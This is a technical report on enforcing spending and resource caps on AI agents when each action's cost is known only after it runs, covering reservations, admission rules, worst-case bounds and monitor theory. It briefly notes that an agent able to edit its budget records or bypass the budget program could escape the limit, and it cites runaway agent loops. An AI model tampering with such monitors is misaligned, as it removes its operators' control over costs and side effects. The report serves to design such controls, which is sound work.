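# Enforcing resource limits on AI agents when costs are estimated before acting and measured afterwards

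## What the estimate, the meter and the limit each do

A resource limit on an AI agent caps how much computing or money the agent may use, or how much it may change files, accounts and other systems. If every action counted for a fixed amount, a program could enforce the limit by adding up the amounts and refusing the first action that would exceed it. But the amount varies for most actions, so the program that controls the agent has to allow or refuse them based on an estimate. The actual amount is known only after the action has run, when it is too late to refuse it.

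### Agents, tokens and prices

Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* documentation defines an agent as an application that plans its own steps to finish a task and calls tools to read files, run commands or edit code. A language model, a program that generates text in response to text, does the planning. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop that connects the model to the tools. The agent puts the user's request into a prompt, the text the model receives, and the model generates a response. If the response includes a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without calling a tool.

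In a worked example from Anthropic, a coding agent repairs a failing test in four turns, a number nobody chose beforehand. The first three turns include tool calls, and in the last the model only reports the repair. A developer can set a maximum number of turns or a maximum spend. A maximum of two turns would have stopped this run before the agent edited anything. With neither setting, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own.

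Companies that offer models charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adds the results. Input tokens make up the prompt, and output tokens make up the response. Cached input tokens are parts of the prompt that the provider has processed recently and can reuse at a discount. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and $2 and $10 for the newer Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. For all three models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

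An agent can spend more on input than on output, because the history of the run goes back into the prompt at every round. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the bills of a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reports that rereading cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports that with a different model, Kimi K3, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Whether input or output costs more depends on the price list and the share of text that is cached, so an estimate that is careful about only input or only output will fail for some agents.

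### Why nobody knows the cost until the call ends

Suppose an agent has a lifetime cap of $10.00 and is billed at Sonnet 4.6 prices, with no caching. A typical call, meaning one query to the model and its response, has 40,000 input tokens, which cost $0.12 at $3 per million. The cost of the output isn't known before the call, because the model generates the response token by token and stops when the response is complete. Current models also generate reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the amount of reasoning varies from request to request, and the customer pays for all of it at the output rate, even if the response shows only a summary of it or none of it.

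However, the developer can cap the output of a request, and Anthropic's models never generate past the cap. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, the output can cost at most another $0.12, so the whole call can cost at most $0.24. If the model stops after 1,500 tokens, the output costs $0.0225 and the whole call costs $0.1425.

Even the input cost in this sum is uncertain. Anthropic's *Token counting* describes a service that counts the input tokens in a request before the developer sends it, but the service rejects requests that use most of the tools Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search. For those requests, the developer gets the count with the response. An earlier edition of the document describes the count as an estimate that may differ slightly from actual use. Caching can also raise the cost. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text in its five-minute cache,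 so if the agent stored all 40,000 tokens, the input would cost $0.15 and the true maximum would be $0.27.

The uncertainty grows when the agent uses tools, because the result of a tool call becomes input for the next model call. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a PDF research paper at about 125,000. At $3 per million tokens, the page adds less than a cent to the next model call and the paper adds $0.375, more than the highest possible cost of the typical call. Retries add to the uncertainty too. The agent tries again when a command fails or the program cannot use an answer, and tokens from a failed attempt cost as much as those from a successful one.

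Bai and colleagues measured how much these factors change the total. They ran eight models four times each on 500 software repair problems. For a given model and problem, the most expensive of the four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the extreme case, runs on the same problem differed by a factor of 30 in tokens. Across 2,700 runs on five problems, Smékal found that repeats of an identical task had a typical spread of a factor of 1.34 (a geometric standard deviation). If costs follow a log-normal distribution, that spread puts the most expensive of four runs at about 1.8 times the cheapest, which is close to Bai and colleagues' average. Ordinary variation is therefore roughly twofold, and the factor of 30 comes from rare runs. A limit has to hold during those rare runs, even though a monthly forecast can average over them.

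Asking the agent for a forecast helps only a little. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and then predict its own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and all eight models underestimated their use. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *BAGEN* that leading models were too optimistic about their budgets and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed.

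Smékal predicted costs more accurately by using statistics. A predictor fitted to earlier tasks was typically 161% off on a new one, and a single trial run costing $0.11 cut the error to 36%. Covering the true cost in 90% of cases would still require multiplying the prediction by 1.9, and the other 10% would cost even more, so the improved prediction is not an upper limit on cost.

### One call, step by step

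An estimator is anything that predicts an action's cost before the action runs. An estimate is sound if it is never below what the provider later charges. For the typical call, $0.24 is sound as long as the token count is right and the agent stores nothing in the cache. An estimate of $0.15, perhaps the average of past calls, would be closer to the actual $0.1425 but unsound, because the provider could charge more than $0.15.

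A meter measures how much of a resource an action uses, during the action or after it. Here the meter is the usage record the provider attaches to the response, which lists 40,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens.

The limit consists of a cap and a rule for accepting actions. The cap is the total amount of a resource that an agent, a run or a group of agents may use. Under the rule, called admission control, the program accepts an action only if its declared cost fits within what is left of the cap. When the program accepts an action, it sets aside an amount from the cap, called a reservation, before the action starts. The action is in flight from when it starts until the program settles it. Settlement replaces the reservation with the measured cost and returns or charges the difference. If the example call is the agent's first, the account changes as follows.

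| Moment | Spent | Reserved | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | $0 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Call in flight | $0 | $0.24 | $9.76 |
| After settlement | $0.1425 | $0 | $9.8575 |

An overrun occurs when one action uses more than the program reserved for it. An overshoot is the amount by which total use exceeds the cap. Suppose the program reserves only $0.15 for a call and the model then writes all 8,000 tokens. The call costs $0.24, an overrun of $0.09. If $5.00 was left under the $10 cap, the total stays below the cap. If only $0.20 was left, the program still admits the call because the $0.15 reservation fits, and the total reaches $10.04, an overshoot of $0.04.

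An overshoot can also happen without any overrun. If $0.30 remains and two agents check the balance at the same moment, each finds enough for a $0.24 call. Both calls can then start and stay within their reservations, yet together spend $0.48. Better estimates would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the admission rule, which let both calls start against the same $0.30.

A hard limit is never exceeded as long as its stated assumptions hold. A soft limit is one that agents usually respect, or that a program enforces only after they have crossed it. For the output of a call, Anthropic offers a hard maximum on tokens and a soft "effort" setting, which influences how much the model reasons but doesn't guarantee a token count. The hard maximum applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes 100 requests can produce up to 100 times that many output tokens.

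Software that tracks the total can also fail by checking it only after a call has returned. Khan (2026) tested two such tools in *Token Budgets*, which collects 63 incidents of agents running over budget. Both tools count dollars, and both let through one call that exceeds the limit before refusing the next, so their limits are soft.

A limit can also be firmer in one unit than in another. *Concordat* (2026) presents a software library for agents in which the program deducts the tokens of every response from a budget and caps the next response's output at the tokens that remain. The library has no price list, so the application built on it has to calculate and deduct the dollar amounts itself. An arithmetic mistake in the application would make the dollar budget wrong without affecting the token budget.

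### Three kinds of resource

How much a limit can achieve depends heavily on whether an action can be interrupted once it has started. A program can stop a calculation halfway, and the resources it has not yet used remain available. The maximum on output tokens works this way, stopping generation at the 8,000th token even if the answer is unfinished.

Once an agent incurs a charge, stopping does not recover the money. A web search through Anthropic's service costs one cent, even if the agent discards the results. Anthropic counts at least five minutes of execution time for code that an agent runs on its servers, so a program halted after ten seconds costs the same as one that runs for four minutes. Stopping a response midway prevents further token charges, but the input and the tokens already generated still cost money.

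Side effects are the changes an agent makes to the world outside its own computation. Some can be undone, for example by restoring an edited file from an earlier version, but an email that has reached its recipient cannot be unsent, and a database deleted without a backup cannot be recovered. Measuring an irreversible action afterwards, however accurately, cannot limit it.

Lin and colleagues make a coarser distinction, between internal budgets for an agent's computation and external budgets for its actions. Purchases and deletions both fall under external budgets, but they differ for enforcement. A seller may refund a purchase, and spending can at least be capped in dollars, but there is no obvious number for how much deletion is too much.

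### What real-time engineering contributes

Engineers who build engine controllers and heart pacemakers have long had this problem with time instead of money. Their programs must respond by a deadline, but a program's running time varies with its input and the state of the hardware. They need to know the worst-case execution time (WCET), which is the longest a program can take on given hardware. They can seldom determine it exactly, so they use estimates that err on the high side.

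Real-time engineering separates three jobs that an agent's budget tends to combine: bounding the time a task can take, admitting the task only if every task would still meet its deadline, and deciding what happens when a task exceeds its bound. This separation is useful because each job can fail or improve without the others. With a tighter bound, the same admission rule lets more tasks in, and a plan for overruns covers the case in which the bound was wrong.

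The field also supplied the words hard and soft. A deadline is hard if missing it counts as a failure of the whole system, as in a pacemaker. It is soft if a late result loses only some of its value, as when a late video frame causes a brief stutter. Some classifications add firm deadlines, after which a result is worthless, although the system can tolerate an occasional miss. These terms describe how bad it would be to miss a deadline, whereas hard and soft, as defined above for an agent's limit, describe what the mechanism can guarantee. A $10.00 cap may therefore be hard even though exceeding it would do little harm, and it may be impossible to set a hard limit on a grave side effect.

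The comparison has other weak points. A real-time task that runs every ten milliseconds gets a new time allowance each period, whereas an agent's lifetime cap never refills. The real-time engineer's own scheduler controls the processor and can take it away from a task. An agent's developer usually rents the model from another company and depends on that company to stop the output and report usage.

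### The central question

When can a limit still be guaranteed if the cost of each action is only an estimate until the action is over? For a single cap the core of the answer is short. Let *S* be the total of all settled costs, *R* the total of all reservations in flight, and *B* the cap. The program admits a new action with reservation *r* only if

*S* + *R* + *r* ≤ *B*.

If no action ever costs more than its reservation, settlement never raises *S* + *R*, so neither the sum nor the spending ever exceeds *B*. Khan states a guarantee of this kind as a proposition. The difficulty lies in meeting its conditions, which are that the estimator never undercounts the input, the provider respects the output cap, the reported usage is never below what the provider bills, and prices stay the same for the whole session.

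The problems in building such a limit come up in a fairly natural order. The builder has to decide which limits can be hard at all, then find an upper bound on an action's cost before it runs. Next, the builder needs a way to reserve and settle costs, which can be modelled on mobile operators' prepaid accounts, and a plan for actions that go over. Several agents may have to share one budget. Money needs separate treatment because some charges arrive late, and side effects need it because some are permanent. An agent might also benefit from errors in the estimates or the meters, so the builder needs a separate check for that. Only tests can show whether the running system keeps to the limit as calculated.

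## Deciding which limits can be hard

A limit can be hard only if the program reserves enough of the cap before an action starts, or can stop the action before it pushes the total over the cap. Otherwise, under the admission rule *S* + *R* + *r* ≤ *B*, how far the total can exceed the cap depends on the reservation *r*, which can be anything from zero to the most the action could cost.

### How far the total can exceed the cap

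Consider the last action that the program admits in a run. Just after admission, settled costs and reservations together come to at most *B*. From then on the total changes only when in-flight actions settle, and each settlement adds the difference between the action's actual cost *c* and its reservation *r*. Therefore

final total ≤ *B* + the sum of (*c* − *r*) over the in-flight actions that overran.

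Software that only measures cost after each action reserves nothing, so *r* is zero and the overshoot can reach the full cost of all actions in progress. For an agent that makes one call at a time, the overshoot can reach the cost of the largest call. With a $10.00 cap and calls that cost up to $0.24, the total can approach $10.24 with one call in progress and $11.20 with five.

If every action reserves a sound estimate, no action overruns and the total never exceeds *B*, however many actions run at once. This requires the program to hold the reserved amount. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a runtime system for agents, distinguishes a reservation from a "preflight" check, which rejects an operation that cannot fit but holds nothing. If $9.76 has been spent, five calls can all pass a preflight check and together bring the total to $10.96.

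| Rule | Highest total, one call at a time | Highest total, five calls in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Read the meter after each call | $10.24 | $11.20 |
| Check that the maximum fits, but hold nothing | $10.00 | $10.96 |
| Reserve the maximum | $10.00 | $10.00 |

A program can also check the total spent before each small step of an action and stop the action once the total reaches the cap. The overshoot is then at most the cost of one step. An output token costs $0.000015, so checking before every output token limits the overshoot to that amount. The input is a much bigger step, because the provider charges $0.12 for all 40,000 tokens of the prompt at once. If the cost of a step is known in advance, the program can avoid even this overshoot by refusing any step that would exceed the cap.

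### What Khan's guarantee assumes

Under five assumptions, Khan's proposition guarantees that a program stays within its spending cap if it computes each reservation from the provider's prices, the limit on output tokens and an estimate of the input tokens.

The estimator must never count fewer input tokens than the provider bills. Khan's estimator for Anthropic's models estimates tokens from the request's length in bytes, then doubles the result because the worst undercount in testing was a factor of 1.88. Without the doubling, a prompt estimated at 40,000 tokens could contain 75,200. A call with that prompt and 8,000 output tokens would cost $0.3456, but the program would have reserved only $0.24.

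A cost limit can be hard only if the provider never bills for more output than the cap allows. Khan says this condition fails for reasoning models, including OpenAI's o-series and Anthropic's models with extended thinking, because the cap does not cover their hidden reasoning tokens. If a provider billed 20,000 such tokens on top of the 8,000 in the example, the call would cost $0.54. Anthropic's documentation conflicts with Khan's account, describing the output maximum as strict. Developers can check a particular model by comparing its usage records with the caps on their requests. For models that exceed their caps, Khan recommends the provider's reasoning controls as the main protection and client-side reservations as a second layer.

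The arithmetic must not overflow. A computer stores a whole number in a fixed number of bits, and a result too large or too small for those bits can wrap around, so that an account that should go slightly below zero shows an enormous balance instead. Khan's program refuses any subtraction that would go below zero. It also requires every budget to be under 2<sup>63</sup> thousandths of a cent, about $92 trillion, so that the sum of two budgets always fits in 64 bits. That limit is far above any sensible budget, but a corrupted number might exceed it.

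A hard limit requires the program to record at least as much at settlement as the provider bills. Suppose the usage record leaves out the output, so that the program records $0.12 for a typical call that costs $0.1425. Each settlement then returns $0.0225 too much. The program admits 82 calls before it stops, and the bill comes to $11.69, which exceeds the $10.00 limit. Khan cites four bug reports about missing usage data in one agent framework, Pydantic AI, and warns that a response cancelled midway may never produce a final usage record. A developer who distrusts the records can refuse all refunds and treat each reservation as spent. The limit then no longer depends on the usage records, but $10.00 pays for only 41 calls.

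Finally, prices must stay the same for the whole session. If they rose by 20% at the start and the program kept using the old list, a $10.00 cap would allow invoiced charges of up to $12.00.

Some of these failures are detected sooner than others. When the estimator undercounts the input or the model exceeds its output cap, the usage record shows the true amount at settlement, and the program stops admitting calls once the total passes the cap. By the inequality above, the total can then exceed the cap only by the overruns of the calls in flight. The program's accounts don't show errors caused by missing usage or outdated prices, so these errors grow with every call until somebody compares the accounts with an invoice.

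Khan offers only partial evidence for the assumptions. Tests support the estimator and, outside reasoning models, the output cap, but Khan did not verify that reported charges were true. The proposition describes an abstract model of the accounts, and Khan does not show whether the compiled program always behaves like that model. The program never exceeded its cap in 160 live runs at different randomness settings. A four-line Python counter that used the same estimator also stayed within the cap in all 30 of its single-agent runs. The protection therefore came from reserving a large enough amount before the call, which any programming language can do. Tools that limited the number of steps were much worse at limiting spending, exceeding a cap of about half a cent by up to 1,395%.

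### Checking only between calls

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a framework that gives an agent budgets for tokens, time and money and halts it when it exceeds one of them. Ye and Tan motivate the framework with a reported incident in which two agents asked each other for clarification in a loop for eleven days, which cost $47,000.

Ye and Tan concede that the framework cannot stop a single call that uses too many tokens, because even providers that stream a response piece by piece report the token total only at the end. It can only refuse the next call. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. Ye and Tan present this as evidence that enforcement works, and the monitor did stop a runaway agent, but only after the agent had exceeded its budget by 40%.

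They call this "hard enforcement" because it doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but the limit is soft, since the program acts only after the agent has crossed it. Such a limit is still very useful. It would have ended the eleven-day loop within a call or two of whatever cap the team had chosen.

The concession applies to programs that wait until after a call to measure its cost, but a program can also bound the cost of a single call in advance. Ye and Tan describe their own cost ceilings as approximate and mention the provider's output cap as a way to bound them. If a program also sets an upper bound on the input and reserves enough for both before the call, the call cannot cost more than the amount reserved, as long as Khan's assumptions hold.

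Their rating of time limits is harder to defend. They list duration limits as fully enforceable, by checking the elapsed time before each action. But an action that starts one second before the deadline can run well past it.

### Events that a monitor can see but not prevent

Computer security has a general theory of what such monitors can do. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that observes a program's steps and halts the program if the next step would break a rule. It proves that such a monitor can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules that forbid some definite bad event. Whether a run breaks such a rule must depend on that run alone, nothing later in the run can undo a violation, and every violation must occur at a definite point, after finitely many steps.

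A cap on total spending meets these conditions if refunds don't count, because once the total passes $10.00, it stays above $10.00. A rule that an agent must eventually finish its task doesn't meet them, because any unfinished run might still finish later.

However, a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. The monitor cannot enforce this rule, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. If the limit is set in execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. For the same reason, a limit of 50 turns on an agent can be hard, but a requirement to deliver a result within ten minutes cannot.

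*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this observation into an exact criterion. It divides events into those a monitor can prevent by halting the program and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One example rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can block every login until enough ticks have passed, so it can enforce the rule. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the run still complies, so the monitor has no reason to halt it. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't enforce the rule because it can't prevent that tick.

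Their theorem says that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold:

- every violation comes from a controllable event;
- a computer can decide which partial runs can still comply;
- a run in which nothing has happened yet complies.

Starting a model call is controllable, but the charge that follows is only observable. Suppose the cap is $10.00 and the agent has spent $9.85 when it starts another call. A typical cost of $0.1425 would bring the total to $9.9925, within the cap, but the maximum cost of $0.24 would bring it to $10.09. The program learns the actual cost only when it is too late to refuse the charge. A rule that limits actual spending to $10.00 therefore fails the theorem's first condition.

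A $10.00 limit on settled costs plus reservations can be hard. If every reservation is at least as large as the call's actual cost, settling a call never raises the total. Only starting a call can then break the limit, and the program can refuse to start one. Actual spending also stays within $10.00, because it can't exceed the total.

As Schneider observed, a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule in place of the intended one, but it will then stop some runs that were acceptable. Here, with $9.85 spent, the program refuses the next call even though a typical call would have fit within the limit.

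Schneider's analysis also requires that the monitor receive every relevant step and that the monitored program be unable to alter the monitor's records. For an agent, this means every model call and paid tool call has to go through the budget program, and the account can't be a file the agent can edit.

### Charging before each step: Ethereum's gas

Ethereum, a public network of computers that run programs and agree on the results, makes each charge controllable by collecting it before doing the work. Its documentation page *Gas and fees* defines gas as a unit of computational effort, and each operation requires a specified amount of it. Whoever submits a transaction sets a gas limit, and the network reserves that amount before running any code. It then deducts the gas for each operation from what is left.

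In the documentation's worked example, a small program has a gas limit of 50,000 units. The transaction first uses a base amount of 21,000. Putting a value into short-lived working memory uses 3 units, and writing a value to permanent storage uses 22,100. The whole program uses a little over 43,100 units, and the sender gets back the remainder, just under 6,900.

With a limit of 40,000, the same program would reach the storage write with fewer than 19,000 units left, so the network would not carry out the write. It would undo every change the program had made, and the sender would lose all 40,000 units because the computers had already done work. A limit of 20,000 would not cover even the base charge, so the network would reject the transaction at the start and charge nothing.

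Gas use stays within the limit in all of these cases, although nobody had to predict how much the whole program would use. The network only needs a set amount of gas for each operation, which is much easier to know in advance. Whether those amounts match the real work is a separate problem.

Ethereum also lets senders set the highest price they will pay per unit of gas, because the basic price can move by up to 12.5% between one batch of transactions and the next. If the basic price is above that maximum, the transaction does not run. A gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency, so a transaction limited to 50,000 units at no more than 30 gwei each can never cost more than 0.0015 ether. Khan's assumption of stable prices is unnecessary when the request includes a maximum price.

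Agents can adopt only part of this design. Ethereum can undo a program's changes because they are all inside the network, but many of an agent's effects occur outside the system that tracks its resource use. Zhang acknowledges in *Agent libOS* that a failed settlement can't reverse an effect that has already happened. Token-by-token metering also depends on the provider that runs the model.

### Keeping back enough for the largest step

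A limit can be hard even when nobody can predict how much of a resource an action will use, as long as the most it could use is known. Research on "bandits with knapsacks" studies this case. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and discovers how good they are only by trying them. The knapsack stands for limited supplies that the choices use up. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) gives the example of a shop that experiments with prices while its stock lasts. The learner finds out how much of each resource a choice used only after making it, but no choice uses more than one unit of any resource.

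In the main version of their model, the process stops when consumption exceeds a budget, so it can overshoot by up to one unit. They also describe a stricter version, which allows only actions that cannot push consumption over a budget and stops when no such action is left. They regard the two as nearly equivalent, because the change amounts to at most one unit of each budget and hardly affects their bounds on the learner's performance. A more recent paper, *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026), checks before every action that the use of each resource is no higher than its budget minus one unit, so recorded use never exceeds the budget.

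For the example agent, one unit is $0.24, so the program stops admitting calls once spending passes $9.76. If every call has the typical cost, it admits 69 calls and spends $9.8325. A program that only checks measured spending after each call would admit 71 calls and spend $10.1175. The hard limit therefore rejects one call that would have fit, the 70th.

The unused remainder is always less than the maximum cost of one action, so it is under 2.4% of a $10.00 cap but could be almost 24% of a $1.00 cap. Using a single margin for all actions also wastes budget if one rare action is far more expensive than the rest. The program can reduce this waste by checking whether each action's own maximum cost fits in the remaining budget, so a cheap call can still run when an expensive one no longer fits.

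The program can also lower the output cap. With $0.1675 left and an input that costs $0.12, it has $0.0475 for output, which pays for 3,166 tokens. If it sets the cap to that number, the 70th call can go ahead safely. *Concordat* adjusts the cap this way for tokens. For dollars, it stops the run only when the remaining amount reaches zero, so the last response can cost more than was left. Until version 0.0.4, the library's code for running agents ignored an exhausted dollar budget.

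### Why a limit on the average is not a hard limit

In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good outcomes, researchers often express a budget as a limit on expected cost. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible subject to

E[*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>*T*</sub>] ≤ *B*,

where *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is the cost of step *t* and E denotes the average over all the ways a run could go. Suppose that 95% of runs cost nothing and 5% cost $20. The average is 0.95 × $0 + 0.05 × $20 = $1, so the policy satisfies a limit of *B* = $1 exactly. Yet one run in twenty costs twenty times the limit, and the chance of at least one such run among twenty is 64%.

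A limit on average cost also limits how often expensive runs can occur. If costs are never negative and average $1, Markov's inequality implies that at most 5% of runs can cost $20 or more. But the same average would also permit 1% of runs to cost $100. Setting a maximum probability of exceeding the budget doesn't rule out expensive runs either, since a policy with a 5% allowance could still produce the $20 runs. By Schneider's theorem, a monitor can't enforce an average directly, because it has to judge each run by itself, and whether a $20 run is acceptable depends on what all the other runs cost.

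*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the similar criticism that a policy can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. It proposes testing each action against a threshold that depends partly on the remaining budget and time. This turns an average into a rule about individual actions, but the test requires an action's cost before the action runs.

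Training an agent to stay within a stated budget improves compliance but does not make the limit hard. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained two small language models with various penalties for overspending and told them at every turn how much budget was left. Before this training, the larger model kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its runs on a set of coding tasks, even though it received the same information. The better penalties raised compliance considerably, but no method achieved perfect compliance across every budget and setting. The penalty that generally produced the best compliance gave a reward of −1 for any run over budget, whether or not the agent had solved the task. Agents trained with it also solved somewhat fewer tasks within budget, perhaps because they became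 hesitant near the limit.

Lamb and colleagues also point out that if a single constraint on an average covers runs with different budgets, a policy can exceed the tight budgets and make up for it by staying under the generous ones. In part of their work, they avoid this by setting a separate constraint for each budget.

Other formulations come closer to a hard limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) surveys methods that add the remaining budget, or the cost so far, to the information the agent uses to choose actions. Some aim to satisfy "almost-sure" constraints, which must hold with probability 1, and others "anytime" constraints, which must hold with probability 1 at every step. The policy with the $20 runs violates both. Enforcing either constraint still requires an upper bound on the next action's cost. An agent with $0.20 left can rule out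 a $0.24 call only if it knows beforehand that the call could cost that much.

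## Setting an upper bound on an action's cost before it runs

Worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis, which real-time engineers use to find a time that no run of a program will exceed, applies only partly to agents. But it shows which actions can have an upper bound and how an estimate that looks careful can still be too low.

### Why every loop needs a limit

No method can find an upper bound on running time for every possible program. As Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues (2008) point out in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, such a method would solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops. If the method gave a bound of ten seconds, a program still running after ten seconds would never stop. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no procedure can solve the halting problem for all programs.

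Real-time engineers write only programs that are certain to stop. They limit how many times each loop can repeat, and they either forbid recursion (a function calling itself) or limit its depth. Kirner and Puschner's *Classification of WCET Analysis Techniques* describes two ways to make a program analysable. The programmer can use a language restricted to rule out programs that nobody could analyse, or use an ordinary language and add the missing facts by hand, such as the maximum number of times a loop can run. A mistake in those facts can make the calculated worst-case execution time too low.

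The main loop of an agent has no such limit built in, but a maximum number of turns supplies the missing fact.

### Safe bounds and tight bounds

A bound is safe if the real running time never exceeds it, and tight if it is not much higher than the real worst case. Wilhelm and colleagues call a method sound if it produces safe bounds, and this report uses "sound estimate" in the same sense.

Static analysis produces safe bounds without running the program. It examines the paths the program could take and combines them with a model of the processor. Where it lacks information, it has to allow for every possibility. For example, if it can't determine whether an instruction will be in the cache (the processor's small, fast memory), it must allow for the slow case. The bound may therefore be well above the program's longest actual running time.

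The alternative is to run the program on many inputs and record the longest time. Nobody can try every input, so the longest recorded time is generally below the true worst case. Wilhelm and colleagues reported that most of industry nevertheless relied on measurement. An agent developer who sets reservations from past bills also relies on measurement. If the most expensive call so far cost $0.18, the next one can still cost $0.24.

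On many processors, assuming the worst at each step and adding up the results does not give a safe upper bound on running time. Wilhelm and colleagues give an example from the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which predicts which way a program will branch and fetches instructions in advance. When an instruction is already in the cache, the processor has time to fetch ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it has to discard the fetched instructions, which have already displaced useful ones from the cache. When the first instruction is missing from the cache, the delay prevents the wrong fetch, and the whole run can finish sooner. Engineers call this a timing anomaly. An analysis has to follow both possibilities, because following only the slower first step would miss the slowest run.

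### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

Probabilistic WCET analysis gives a time together with a limit on how often runs may exceed it. If *C* is the running time of one run, the claim has the form

P(*C* > *b*) ≤ *p*,

where *p* might be one in a billion. Engineers often find *b* by timing many runs and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to estimate times beyond the longest one they observed. The claim holds only if the runs they timed are representative of later ones.

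Small chances of exceeding a reservation add up over an agent's many calls. If each call has at most a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding its reservation, the chance that at least one of 70 calls does so is at most 7%. This holds even if the calls aren't independent, but the one in 1,000 limit has to be right for every call.

Establishing such a figure takes many trials. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so supporting a claim of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials. The results become less relevant when the developer rewrites the prompt or the provider changes the model. A spending limit based on such a bound is soft, because some runs will exceed it even if the probability is correct.

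### Bounding a call, a tool and a task

A call to a language model is much easier to bound than most programs, because the provider charges by the token and stops the output at a cap. If *n* is the most input tokens the provider could count, *m* is the output cap, and *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> are the prices per token, then

cost ≤ *p*<sub>in</sub> × *n* + *p*<sub>out</sub> × *m*.

For the typical call, the two terms are the familiar $0.12 for input and $0.12 for output, $0.24 in all.

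This calculation assumes a single attempt, billed at the ordinary input price. The bound can ignore discounts for cached input because they only lower the cost, but storing the prompt in the cache raises the bound to $0.27. If the software that sends the request may retry it twice, and the provider charges for every attempt, the bound is $0.72. Each search on the provider's servers adds a fee, and its results add input tokens, so a request that allows searches needs limits on both the fees and the added tokens.

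Whether a program can bound the cost of a tool call depends on how the tool charges. A timeout bounds the cost of a tool that charges for running time, as long as the charges stop when the program halts the tool. For a purchase, the program can refuse any price above a limit. The program also has to limit the length of the tool's result, because the result becomes part of the next prompt.

A whole task has a bound only if the number of steps and retries does. Suppose the first prompt has 40,000 tokens and each step can add at most 8,000 tokens of output and 2,000 tokens of tool results. Each step then adds up to 10,000 tokens to every later prompt, which costs $0.03 per later call. For *N* steps, the total is at most

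$0.24 × *N* + $0.03 × *N*(*N* − 1) / 2.

Ten steps can cost up to $3.75 and 20 steps up to $10.50, so a limit of 19 steps guarantees the task fits within the $10.00 cap. Allowing one retry per step doubles these amounts, even if failed attempts add nothing to the prompt. If each of the 20 steps produced the typical 1,500 tokens of output, the task would cost about $4.85, less than half the $10.50 bound.

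The second term in this formula comes from calls paying again for text that earlier calls added. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, derive an exact rule for it. They divide a run into segments and describe each segment by its number of calls *n*, the growth *g* of the prompt, and the tokens *b* that it uses beyond rereading its starting prompt at every call. When segment *B* follows segment *A*, the combined value is

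*b*<sub>*A*</sub> + *b*<sub>*B*</sub> + *n*<sub>*B*</sub> × *g*<sub>*A*</sub>.

In the ten-step task, the first five steps can add 50,000 tokens to the prompt, and each of the last five calls reads them again, which adds 250,000 input tokens, or $0.75. A developer who bounded each half separately, with a starting prompt of 40,000 tokens for both, would get $1.50 per half, and the $3.00 total would omit that $0.75. Early WCET methods also added the bounds of successive pieces of code. Wilhelm and colleagues explain that this no longer works well on modern processors, because the time one piece takes depends on what the previous piece left in the cache.

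A program can enforce a hard cap without a bound for the whole task, because the admission rule uses only the cost of the next action. The task bound shows whether the agent can finish before the money runs out.

Tightening the bound on one call can raise the worst-case total for the task, much like a timing anomaly. Lowering the output cap from 8,000 tokens to 1,000 reduces the call's maximum cost from $0.24 to $0.135. But a typical response needs 1,500 tokens, so the lower cap cuts it off. If the program then repeats the call with the original cap, the two attempts can cost $0.375 together.

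### How much margin the input needs

The output cap limits the output tokens, but the program also needs an upper limit on the input tokens. For OpenAI's models and those hosted on the service Groq, Khan uses the length of the request in bytes as the estimate. A token normally represents at least one byte of text, so the text in a request can't contain more tokens than bytes. The number of input tokens stayed within this estimate in all 14 of Khan's test conditions with deliberately difficult prompts.

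Anthropic's models need a margin on top of this. Khan warns that a provider may add text after the client sends the request, for example by expanding tool descriptions. Khan doubled the estimate because it was too low by a factor of 1.88 for nested tool schemas, which are tool descriptions whose parameters contain further parameters. Doubling leaves only about 6% to spare, and a change in how the provider divides text into tokens could use that up without any change to the agent.

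The estimator also has to measure the whole request, including the tool descriptions. Khan tested a Python imitation with a coarser estimator, and it overspent on both Anthropic and Groq because it reserved too little.

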